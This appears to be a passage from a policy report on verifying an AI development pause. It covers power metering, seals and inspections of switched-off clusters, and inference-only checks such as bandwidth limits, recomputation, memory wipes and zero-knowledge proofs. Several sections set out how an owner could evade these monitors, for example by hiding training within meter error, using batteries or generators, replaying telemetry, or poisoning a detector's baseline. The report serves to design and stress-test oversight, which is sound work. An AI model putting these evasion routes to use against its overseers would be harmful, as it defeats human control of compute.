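In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to the scenario's claim that its inspections would work without trust. He argues that each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, as well as the inspectors and their equipment. Sales records reduce the need to trust a declaration, but less so for chips a country makes itself. If China left 50,000 domestically made chips off its declaration, American satellites would have a good chance of finding the building if it held them all, but probably not if the chips were spread among 50 buildings the size of a supermarket.

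## Showing that clusters are switched off

Once a verifier knows where a cluster is, the easiest claim to check about its use is that it is switched off. Any sign of computing is a violation, so inspectors don't need to see any code, weights or logs. However, the owner can't use the cluster for inference either.

Article VII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires owners to accept continuous on-site checks of how they use their chips. If the treaty's technical body decides that the available methods can't rule out prohibited work at a site, paragraph 3 requires the owner to power off the chips. Ongoing checks, by inspectors or another approved method, must then confirm that the chips stay off. Scher and colleagues see constant on-site monitoring and shutdown as the only options for now, because remote monitoring is not yet reliable.

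### How much power a server draws

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power drawn by a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured servers with four H100s at another US government laboratory, but counted only the chips and main processors, leaving out parts such as fans.

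| State | Eight-chip server (Latif and colleagues) | Four-chip server (Vercellino and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplugged | 0 | 0 |
| Idle | 1.86 kW | 0.42 kW |
| Training an image model | 4.7 to 6.3 kW | 0.8 to 3 kW |
| Training a language model | 7.9 kW | Not given per server |
| Serving a language model under heavy demand | Not measured | 2.8 to 2.9 kW |
| Rated maximum | 10.2 kW | 3.5 kW |

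An idle server draws 12% to 18% of its rated maximum power and a busy one about 80%, so the two are easy to tell apart with a meter on a single server. But average power does not show whether a busy server is training a language model or serving one, because both take about 80%.

Idle power also varies. According to *The Model Parking Tax* (2026), an H100 draws 72 watts at rest and 122 watts with a program loaded and waiting, however much of its memory the model fills. Across 70,000 chips, the difference comes to 3.5 MW. About 4,600 idle chips would add the same load if they started training, so a meter on the whole site could not distinguish that from programs being loaded on all 70,000.

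### Building a power baseline

A power baseline is a site's recorded electricity draw before the pause. The total includes cooling and electrical losses, which engineers express as a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

site draw = PUE × draw of the computing equipment

PUE is always above 1, and at many sites it rises in hot weather. If a site's servers drew a constant 70 MW and its PUE were 1.1 in January and 1.3 in July, the whole site would draw 77 MW in January and 91 MW in July. A verifier should therefore compare July's power draw with the previous July's, or put separate meters on the servers and the cooling equipment.

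Customer demand also affects a site's total power draw. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year of power use, excluding cooling, at a 1 MW site that serves a language model. With 40% of its servers busy on average, the site drew 0.39 MW on average and 0.80 MW at its peak. Demand rose after 9 a.m., dropped after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends, so power draw could fall by half just because it was night. If every server sat idle, the site would draw about 0.12 MW, so a lower reading would mean that the owner had switched some off.

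*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares the hourly power use of AI training to that of a large industrial load that runs at nearly constant power for days or months. An hourly power record could therefore show roughly when a dedicated training cluster stopped.

A verifier without past records could estimate a site's expected power draw from a list of its equipment, but this is less accurate. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found that estimates based on rated power were off by 27% to 37% for training runs. Their model, fitted to measurements, was off by 11.4% on average.

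When a site's power draw falls to zero, the baseline mainly shows that the meter covers the servers. If 78 MW flowed through a set of cables last month and almost nothing flows through them now, the equipment they fed has lost that supply. An owner who expected a pause could inflate the baseline by running servers harder beforehand. That would help if the rule required a cut of, say, 50%, but not if it required zero.

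### How many chips could still run at a 100 MW site

If cooling and losses add 12%, a site with 70,000 H100s in 8,750 eight-chip servers would draw 100 MW with every server at its rated maximum. Based on figures from Latif and colleagues, the site would draw about 78 MW with every server training a language model and 18 MW with every server idle.

Even if the owner shuts down every server, the site still needs some power for lights, pumps and offices. The owner could hide running servers within the verifier's uncertainty about this load plus the meter's error. Each training server needs about 8.9 kW including cooling, so a total uncertainty of 1 MW could hide 113 servers.

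| What the owner declares | What the verifier can establish | Chips that could be training | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All servers off | Site draw to within 0.1 MW | 90 | 11 months |
| All servers off | Site draw to within 1 MW | 900 | 32 days |
| All servers idle | Site draw exactly | 16,400 | Under 2 days |

The last row assumes a perfect meter. The owner unplugs three-quarters of the servers, which frees enough power for the rest to train while the total stays at 18 MW. The remaining 16,400 chips could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 18 days. An order to leave a cluster idle is therefore nearly worthless if the verifier can read only the site's total power draw.

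Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, express the problem as a formula. When energy is the only constraint, the most computing an owner could hide, as a share of what the machine could do, is:

h × (r_high − r_low) / c + ΔE / (c × C)

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that one operation of that work could take, c is the least energy a hidden operation could take, ΔE is the uncertainty in overhead energy, and C is the number of operations the machine could perform in the period. If the owner declares no work for a cluster, h is zero and only the second term remains. That term shrinks only if the verifier can observe the idle state on site, or if the rules limit which idle states the owner may use.

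A verifier can learn much less from the total energy use of working chips. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, a verifier with an energy meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. They showed that an owner could in practice hide work equal to at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. Extra restrictions, such as letting the verifier re-run the declared work, reduced the worst case to 0.059.

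Meters on each rack help but may not be enough. Each rack at Brookhaven holds five servers, which together draw 9.3 kW when idle. With three unplugged, one idle and one training, the rack would draw 9.8 kW, only 5% more. A meter on each server would show this immediately.

An error in measuring power matters more with newer chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a cluster of Nvidia GB200s can do 1.9 times as much work as one of H100s within the same power budget, so each unmeasured megawatt could hide nearly twice as much computing.

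### Whether a power trace can reveal training

An owner may want to keep part of a site running for customers, and a verifier would then want to confirm from power use alone that no training is happening there. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this would probably be difficult against a determined state. Several studies tested it in 2026 and got better results than their view suggests, though mostly on single chips.

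Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made the most detailed measurements, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second. The chip ran 17 language models, in both training and inference, and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The main clue was a brief dip in power during each training step, when the chip updates the weights.

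They then disguised training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises. The hardest disguise mixed small updates to a few added weights with a lot of decoy inference, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

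In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect hidden training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power and temperature, sampled once a second. Detection accuracy was about 98% on average but only 43% against the best disguise. The readings also pass through software that the chips' owner controls, so an owner who was cheating could replay old ones.

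The designers of a classifier have to anticipate how owners will cheat. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a program to recognize permitted work and flag everything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 70,000 chips would produce about 8,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine readings or flag only longer anomalies.

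The method fails if the owner can tamper with the examples of permitted work. When Kimpson slipped 18 windows of training into the 340 used to set the alarm level, the program missed all training that ran alongside inference. It still flagged more than 99% of training that ran openly, so a simple test of the alarm would not have exposed the problem.

A power meter for a whole building is more practical than probes on every chip, which would be expensive. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. The program caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with a 1% false alarm rate. These results come from simulated data,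 because companies keep measurements of entire data centers private.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Some existing equipment is too slow. *Green500* (2026), an account of measurements on a cluster of 336 H100s, describes rack meters that report once a second.

An owner can blur the rhythm of training by varying the amount of work in each step. The best version of this technique hid 73% of five-minute samples, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of such runs. In a small experiment, it also took 93% more computing to train an equally good model. Innocent work, including large batches of inference, can have a similar rhythm. Monitoring the rhythm is promising as evidence for a pause, but it still needs a trial at a real data center.

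### Generators and batteries

On-site generators can also keep a declared site's power use out of the grid's records. If the owner of the 100 MW site has 20 MW of gas turbines, the grid reading could drop to zero while 18,000 chips kept training. The verifier therefore needs meters on the cables that feed the servers, and on any generators or their fuel supply. A cluster that is off doesn't need backup generators, so inspectors could also have the owner disable them.

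Batteries are less useful for hiding a whole run because someone has to recharge them. On the figures above, a 10^24 FLOP run uses about 770 MWh including cooling. A 100 MWh battery filled before the pause would cover about an eighth of that.

However, batteries can hide the once-a-second rhythm at a site that is still running. They discharge while the chips compute and recharge while the chips exchange results, so the grid meter shows a steady draw. Data centers may install them for innocent reasons, since swings in power demand also cause problems for the grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, whose charging would follow the same rhythm.

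### Seals, cameras and disconnected cables

Physical checks can give much stronger assurance than a meter at the gate. Inspectors would begin by counting the racks and comparing a sample of serial numbers with the register. The owner would then shut the site down row by row while inspectors watched the meters. Shutting down a row of 50 servers that had been training should lower the reading by about 400 kW. A much smaller drop would mean that something else was drawing power or that the meter was in the wrong place.

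Next, staff would open the circuit breakers, unplug the servers and remove the cables that link them. Removing the cables matters because large runs need many servers working together. One server with eight H100s would need about ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP on its own. But in about a year it could reach 10^23 FLOP, the draft treaty's lower limit for further training of an existing model, so removing the cables would not prevent that training if the server still had power.

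Inspectors would put seals on the breakers, the cable ducts and the doors. A seal shows afterward that somebody broke in, though it cannot keep them out, and a camera can show the break-in as it happens. MIRI's *Summary*, a digest of Scher and Thiergart's paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says inspectors could, with current technology, also examine chips for tampering and audit a site's security. Custom sensors will take longer. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture.

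Return visits to a switched-off data center would be quick. At five servers to a rack, the example site has 1,750 racks, and an inspector who spent a minute on each could check them all in about 29 hours. A running server is warm and loud, so the inspector could check every server in that time instead of a sample. An inspector would learn far less by walking through a working data center, because the servers look alike whatever they are computing.

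An owner could still move servers to another room or swap them for empty cases. The draft treaty requires the technical body to approve every transfer of chips, and it lets inspectors watch the transfer and the body demand records of who held the chips along the way. Exits also need watching, because 40 servers, enough for a 10^24 FLOP run in 90 days, could leave in a single truck. The INF Treaty set a precedent by letting inspectors weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving a missile factory. Challenge inspections would cover the other buildings on the campus.

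Scher and colleagues say that sites too sensitive for foreigners to walk around freely, such as military data centers, could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits. Shutdown is fairly well suited to such sites, because a camera pointed at a sealed breaker reveals very little about what the computers used to do.

### How many inspectors a shutdown would need

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, according to Scher and colleagues. Stationing two at each of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW would take 670 to 2,650 inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, which would bring the total to between $54 million and $345 million a year. Many of those data centers hold few AI chips, so the number of inspectors needed could be lower.

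Two residents can't be on duty all the time. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes about five staff, so keeping two there takes about ten, at a cost of $0.8 million to $1.3 million a year. Cameras and seals could replace most of the night shifts at a switched-off site if someone could respond quickly to an alarm.

### How quickly a cluster could restart

A party that leaves the pause can restart an idle cluster almost at once. Vercellino and colleagues found that training jobs on up to 16 servers took about three minutes to load the model and data before training began. A cluster of thousands of servers would take longer, but probably hours at most. The other times below are rough estimates for the 70,000-chip site.

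| State of the cluster | Work needed before training resumes | Restart time |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Load the training program | Minutes to hours |
| Off, with sealed breakers | Break the seals, restore power and cooling, test the servers | Days |
| Power and network cables removed | Reconnect and test 8,750 servers | Weeks |
| Servers moved to a distant store | Ship, install, connect and test them | Months |

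If one technician took half an hour to reconnect a server, 50 technicians would need 11 working days to reconnect the entire site. But a cheat who needed only 40 servers could have four people reconnect them in an afternoon. At a low compute threshold, removing cables therefore does little to delay a small secret run, and the verifier has to rely on seals and cameras, and on having the 90 days of the run in which to detect it.

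In an open breakout, by contrast, the owner would use every chip. All 70,000 H100s could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in ten hours, 10^25 in four days and 10^26 in six weeks. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any cluster within 12 hours. At an idle site of this size, a 10^24 FLOP run could finish before they arrived. Other governments would have perhaps a week or two to respond if the cables had been removed, and several months if the servers had been moved to a distant store.

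Moving the servers has a drawback, since chips in crates are easier to steal than chips in a rack under a camera. The verifier would have to guard and count the chips at the new location, and some could be diverted on each journey.

### What it costs to leave chips unused

At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips at the example site cost about $2.2 billion. If they are useful for four years, each year of shutdown wastes about $550 million, not counting the building or lost sales. Even ten inspectors would add less than 0.3% to that. Idle hardware is the main expense of a verified shutdown, so using fewer inspectors would save little.

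Leaving the servers idle costs even more than switching them off. The site would use about 160 GWh of electricity a year, which would cost $13 million at $80 per MWh. The owner would then be able to restart faster, which the other parties want to prevent.

How much a shutdown would affect customers depends on how much spare capacity the company has. In the simulation by Vercellino and colleagues, a site with 60% of its servers busy on average failed to answer about 3% of requests in time, and one with 80% busy failed to answer about 15%. If a company's servers were 40% busy and it switched off half of them, the rest would be about 80% busy. Customers would notice some delays and refusals, but most requests would still be answered. A company whose servers were already 80% busy could switch off very few without turning more customers away.

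## Showing that running clusters are not training

Inference-only verification is a set of checks meant to show that running chips are only serving approved models, not training. It would let a company keep serving its customers during a pause and avoid most of the cost of a shutdown. Engineers have built parts of such a system, and some improved greatly in 2026, but no complete system seems to have passed a published test against someone determined to cheat.

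Chips training the same model have to store changes to its weights and send them to each other, which inference does not require. A verifier can therefore restrict or examine the data that leaves each rack, erase whatever the rack has stored, or require proof that an approved model produced the output.

The checks don't have to make training impossible. *AI 2040*'s lowest estimate of the computing power that could escape monitoring is 0.1% of the world's total. If checks slowed training on the other 99.9% by a factor of 1,000, the monitored chips would be about as useful to someone cheating as the hidden ones, and slowing them further would gain little. At the site with 70,000 H100s from the previous section, a thousandfold slowdown would leave the equivalent of 70 chips, which would take more than a year to reach 10^24 FLOP. A tenfold slowdown would leave the equivalent of 7,000 chips, which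 would take four days.

### Limits on bandwidth between racks

The racks in an AI data center usually share two networks. A very fast internal one carries weight updates during training, and a slower one carries customers' requests and the answers. *AI 2040* proposes removing the internal network, and inspectors could confirm the removal by looking. The slower network can also carry a lot of data, so the verifier would have to limit its traffic too, with a device on each rack's cable that measures the bytes passing in and out.

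Suppose the limit is 10 MB/s per rack and the model has a trillion weights, each stored as one byte. Sending one full update takes:

10^12 bytes / 10^7 bytes per second = 10^5 seconds ≈ 28 hours

An ordinary training run needs thousands of sequential steps, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an analysis of how quickly governments could deploy checks on training. The racks normally exchange updates at every step, so even 1,000 steps would take more than three years.

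| Data rate per rack | Time to send one trillion-byte update | Time to send 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 GB/s (fast internal network) | 2.5 seconds | 42 minutes |
| 100 MB/s | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100 KB/s | 116 days | 317 years |

Inference needs far less bandwidth than training because text is compact. In late 2025 Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. If each rack held 100 H100-equivalents, that would be about 6,000 tokens, or 20 KB, per second per rack. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore considers a limit as low as 100 KB/s. Other rough estimates are a few megabytes per second, which would fit under a limit of 10 MB/s but not 100 KB/s. Models that process or generate video would need more bandwidth than text services.

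Bandwidth limits reveal almost nothing about a company's work, since the verifier learns only how much data moved. They also place little burden on text services, though companies might have to rewrite some software so that each conversation stays within one rack.

Limits on traffic between racks work less well when the compute threshold is low. Sending an update for a model with 30 billion weights takes only 50 minutes at 10 MB/s. A single rack with the computing power of 100 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten months without sending anything to another rack, so these limits would not stop it.

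Newer training methods weaken the limits at higher thresholds too. Developers have commercial reasons to reduce communication, such as linking distant data centers, and have trained a 72-billion-weight model over ordinary internet connections. That run used about 20 copies of the model, while a frontier data center would need thousands, so nobody knows how well the approach scales. A rough extrapolation suggests a 10 MB/s limit might slow such training only tenfold.

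Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem. A model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which is inference and needs little communication. For this reason, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes of inference-only verification would hardly slow training.

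The usual reply is to combine bandwidth limits with stricter checks. The same analysis names three, any one of which it expects to make training with today's algorithms impractical:

- accounting for more than 95% of the computing done on the site
- wiping each rack's memory every few minutes
- recomputing outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could be anything else

The checks depend on training needing more communication than inference, which is true of today's algorithms but may not always be. One guess is that developers would need at least a year to invent algorithms that get around the checks, if they could do it at all. That guess does not cover research done by AI systems.

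### Network taps and recomputation

Recomputation means re-running a random sample of logged work on separate hardware to see whether the outputs match. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most detailed plan. Cankaya invites outside experts to find mistakes in the draft. The plan has four steps.

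1. A tap on each cable copies the traffic and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier receives only the signed hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The owner loads the matching data into a sealed computer with no outside connection, which confirms that the data fit the hashes.
4. That computer repeats the work and compares the results with the recorded outputs. It releases only an answer in a format that both sides agreed in advance, such as pass or fail.

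A rack that was secretly training would send out weight updates, which the declared model would not produce from the recorded inputs. The owner could not substitute other data afterward, because the hashes would no longer match.

Re-running a program and getting matching outputs shows that the program ran, but not that it was inference, because a training program would pass the same test. No method can correctly classify every possible program as training or inference. *AI 2040* avoids this problem by allowing only approved inference code and weights, so the verifier can check the declared program against a list instead of interpreting it.

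The sample of re-run requests can be small. If the recomputing hardware has 1% of the site's computing power but is ten times less efficient, because it has to run software written for other chips, it can re-run one request in 1,000. If 3,000 requests were false, checking this sample would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. An unusually long request, of a million tokens to a model with 100 billion weights, takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Even 3,000 such requests would use less than a thousandth of the computation in a 10^24 FLOP training run, so a cheat would almost certainly be caught long before finishing the run.

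That calculation assumes that the comparison detects every false output. In practice, honest outputs sometimes fail to match because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the share of outputs left unexplained at 1% in current prototypes. With a limit of 100 KB/s, a rack could then send out about 1 KB/s that the verifier cannot explain. Cutting the share to 0.01% would reduce that to 10 bytes per second.

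Software can reduce the mismatch by making chips do the arithmetic in the same order every time. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that this lowers its performance by about 5%, and DeepSeek reports a minimal loss. Verifiers can also compare the numbers a model computes internally, not just its final text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces compact fingerprints of these numbers, which can reveal that a provider has changed the model, the prompt or the numerical precision.

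Some mismatches will still have innocent causes, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one in 100,000 checks of honest work failed, a million such checks would produce ten false alarms. The draft therefore calls for tests to find the typical causes beforehand. When a mismatch occurred, the parties would follow agreed steps, each disclosing more than the last, until they could attribute it to a fault or to cheating.

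### What recomputation could expose

The recomputing machine has to handle customers' prompts and the company's weights, so who built it matters. If the verifier built it, the verifier can be confident about which program it runs, but the owner will worry that it leaks secrets.

Physical isolation reduces that risk. Cankaya estimates in separate work that isolation could limit secret transmissions to a few kilobits per second for less than 1% of the cost of the data center. At one kilobit per second, copying out a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years. But a customer's medical history or an idea for a better algorithm may fit on a page, which could leak in under a minute.

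If the owner supplies the machine, the secrets are safer, but the verifier has to judge the code without seeing it. Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose doing this by limiting the size of each piece of work. They call a workload compartmentalized if it divides into separate computations, each with a small input, a small output and little arithmetic. Every output must be reproducible from its own input and a frozen copy of the code and weights.

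Ordinary inference meets these conditions easily. A million tokens of input take up about 2 MB. Reproducing the final weights of a training run on a trillion tokens would take about a million times as much input and computing. Dividing the run into small steps wouldn't help, because each step would need the state left by earlier steps as input. For a very large current model, that state would be 10 to 20 terabytes, several million times the allowed input.

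These margins are large enough that the limits don't need to be exact. It is less clear how a verifier who can't see the weights would confirm that the frozen copy is an approved model. Memory wipes and bandwidth limits might partly solve this problem.

Cankaya tries to avoid relying on either side's chips alone. Several simple taps from different suppliers would compute the same hashes and check each other, and the owner would receive a copy of everything they sent out. Guards, cameras and sensors would watch for tampering and for radio or sound signals from the servers. In the draft, Cankaya aims to keep the cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For the 70,000-chip site, whose chips cost about $2.2 billion, those limits would be about $220 million and $22 million.

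### The Amodo and Lucid tests

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two groups that are testing parts of this approach on real hardware. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200s. The system uses a method called DiFR, which compares a model's outputs with those of a reference copy and allows for small numerical differences. The firm is also working on hashing network traffic, designing taps, analyzing power use and wiping memory.

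Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the testbed's checks. The team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This kind of test could supply a meaningful catch rate.

Amodo gives the designs of the two projects but no detection rates. A successful pilot on one rack would show that taps and recomputation can work together on current hardware, but not whether the error rate stays low across thousands of racks running different models for millions of customers.

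### Memory wipes

A rack that serves an approved model doesn't need to store anything besides that model for long, whereas a rack that is training has to keep the changed weights and other records of its progress. The verifier could therefore have each rack erase its memory at intervals and reload only approved weights.

The owner has to prove that the erasure happened. In one design, the verifier has the chips fill their memory with random-looking data, generated from a starting number that both sides know. The verifier then asks for random pieces of the data and checks the answers. The data take some time to generate, so a chip can return a piece quickly only if it is storing it. If the data fill nearly all the memory, no room is left for a secret model.

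The wipe has to erase almost all of the memory. A rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each has about 19,200 GB, and a small model of 1 GB would fit into 0.005% of it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore sets the requirement at more than 99.99% of memory and says wipes may be impractical, partly because some memory is hidden behind the manufacturer's firmware.

Amodo's first trial fell far short of that. Provably wiping a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 TB unwiped, enough to store 100 copies of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Keeping storage drives out of the racks might eliminate most of the unwiped space and cut the time to about 43 minutes. A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up 3% of the rack's working time, compared with 14% for a 24-hour wipe once a week.

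The bandwidth limit determines how often wipes are needed. At 10 MB/s, a rack can receive almost a trillion-byte update in a day, so a daily wipe would accomplish little. At 100 KB/s with a wipe every five minutes, it could receive only 30 MB between wipes. Combining a bandwidth limit with wipes is much stronger than using either alone, and it reveals no secrets because the verifier sees only random data. But the wipes would need to take seconds, and the first trial took a day.

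### Accounting for the rest of the computing

Recomputation can show that a rack's declared work was real, but not that the rack did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, the verifier has to compare the declared work with the rack's capacity. It re-runs a sample of requests, records how many chip-hours they take, and scales this up to the whole declared workload. The verifier can do a similar check on memory by working out how much the declared work needs and having the rest filled with random data.

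Company logs like those Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* could supply the declared totals. Current probes like Kimpson's could flag chips whose power use did not fit those totals.

The 95% target is good enough only for high compute thresholds. At the 70,000-chip site, the unexplained 5% would be equivalent to 3,500 chips. Those chips would take more than two years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only 83 days to reach 10^25 and about eight days to reach 10^24. A pause with a low threshold would need much better accounts or a second check to rule out training on the remaining chips.

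Idle time makes it harder to show that a cluster is not training. Customers send fewer requests at night, and an owner whose servers are 40% busy has to account for the other 60% of capacity, for example by switching off idle servers or filling their memory with random data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is data that shows a statement is true without revealing why. For inference, the statement is that a particular model produced a given output from a given input. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of one exact set of weights. Anyone can then check a proof against the commitment without seeing the weights, though such proofs usually reveal the model's general structure.

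If every approved commitment dates from before the pause, a newly trained model can't produce a valid proof, because its weights would have a different fingerprint. A weight update sent out in place of an answer would also fail, as it would under recomputation, because the approved model would not have output it. Proofs therefore provide most of the assurance of recomputation on the verifier's own machine, with much less risk to the owner's secrets.

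These proofs have been slow to produce. In one early experiment on tiny models, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the inference itself. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still put the best systems at thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), published in November, measured a system called zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights. It took 341 times as long as ordinary inference for 1,024 tokens and 249 times as long for 2,048.

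Anthropic and several academic partners went further the same month with FlashProve, an open-source prototype. It can prove the replies of Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The overhead was about 72 times the chip time of ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). These figures come from different models and machines, so they are only roughly comparable, but the overhead has plainly fallen a long way.

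One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. The commitment covers about 16 million requests and takes 39 minutes to prepare. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

A company could not practically prove every reply, because that would take 72 times as much computing as generating them, but proving a random sample is enough. If the 70,000-chip site set aside 0.1% of its chips, or 70 H100s, it could prove one request in 72,000 to 94,000, which is about 650,000 full-length requests a day. If the owner falsified 280,000 requests, the sample would have at least a 95% chance of including one. At 1,024 tokens each, those 280,000 requests would contain about a gigabyte of text, a thousandth of the size of one update to a trillion-weight model.

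By this reasoning, even the million-fold overhead might have been tolerable. With the same 0.1% of chips, the owner could have proved one token in a billion. A cheating owner might then have sent out a few gigabytes of false text before detection became likely. That amount rises to tens of terabytes if the false steps could also pass the model's internal data between racks, so proofs still work best alongside limits on what leaves each rack.

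Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Its listed uses include letting regulators confirm that hardware serves inference, according to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026). But a valid proof shows only that an approved model wrote a reply, not what the chips did between replies, so the verifier still has to account for the remaining computing.

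FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, while real requests are often ten times as long or more. Its security depends on the software being correct, and mistakes in earlier proof systems have sometimes let people prove false statements. To guard against this, the team wrote a second, slower program for checking proofs and used the proof assistant Lean to show that this program accepts only the statements it should. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so people still have to compare them by hand.

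### Whether to check inference first

*AI 2040* recommends making inference-only verification work first and adding verified training later. This order makes technical sense because inference is easier to verify. An inference provider uses a fairly short list of fixed models, and a verifier can rerun any request independently. Training changes the weights at every step, and researchers keep rewriting the code. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical method of verifying training exists, so rules based on training compute depend on what companies report about themselves.

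In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, Lui (December 1, 2026) warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into inference-only verification. The alternative she describes is to check that a training run stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. This is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue. She doesn't argue that inference-only verification is useless, or that researchers should rush into verifying training instead.

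A site under inference-only verification can't train anything, but all the main proposals allow some training below their compute limits. Developers could do the permitted training on separate clusters too small to break the rule. How much checking those clusters would need depends on the limit. Under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach the limit, so a verifier could let it run with little more than a chip count and a check that nobody had linked it to other clusters. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, 79 H100s could reach the limit in a year, so almost any cluster useful for research would need checks on the training itself.

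Governments would also need verified training to end a pause gradually by allowing larger runs under supervision. If researchers had neglected it, governments might have to either keep a complete ban or give up verification.

The growth of reinforcement learning adds to the case for spreading the effort. If more of the work of improving a model looks like inference, a rule that permits all inference becomes harder to enforce and perhaps less useful. A list of approved models helps because an improved model would not be on it, but only if the verifier checks outputs closely enough to notice the change.

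For a pause that starts soon, checking inference first still seems better because the methods are closer to working and address the prohibited activity directly. Lui's objection is a good reason to fund training verification at the same time, especially since it will probably take longer.

### What is ready now

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates which methods engineers could deploy securely with a year's notice.

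| Method | Ready within a year? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Removing fast cables between racks | Yes | Some training needs little communication |
| Bandwidth limits | Yes, to about 100 KB/s | The same |
| Recomputation | Probably | Getting unexplained traffic below 1% |
| Memory wipes | Perhaps not | Erasing more than 99.99% of memory |
| Accounting for computing or memory | Probably | Nobody had demonstrated a robust version |

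In a later note, its author was more optimistic about the methods in the last three rows, especially recomputation and accounting for memory, and expected prototypes of some of them within months. FlashProve may add proofs to the list, though it is still a research prototype.

A government that wanted a pause this month could have inspectors watch technicians replace a cluster's fast cables with slower links. At 100 MB/s, 1,000 exchanges of a trillion-byte update would take 116 days instead of 42 minutes. That would obstruct ordinary training of very large models, but it would do little to hinder reinforcement learning or the training of smaller models. It also would not show that the cluster was doing only inference.

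A rival government would therefore have good reason to insist on a shutdown at first. David (in Somerville) says the new tools would let data centers turn back on, and thinks a treaty would be cheaper and more likely if they were closer to ready. The figures for the example site support this. Equipping it would cost $220 million even at the upper end of Cankaya's target, while a year of shutdown would waste about $550 million worth of chips. The owner could begin with every rack off and restart them in stages as each method passed its tests.

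## Company records, staff and new models as evidence

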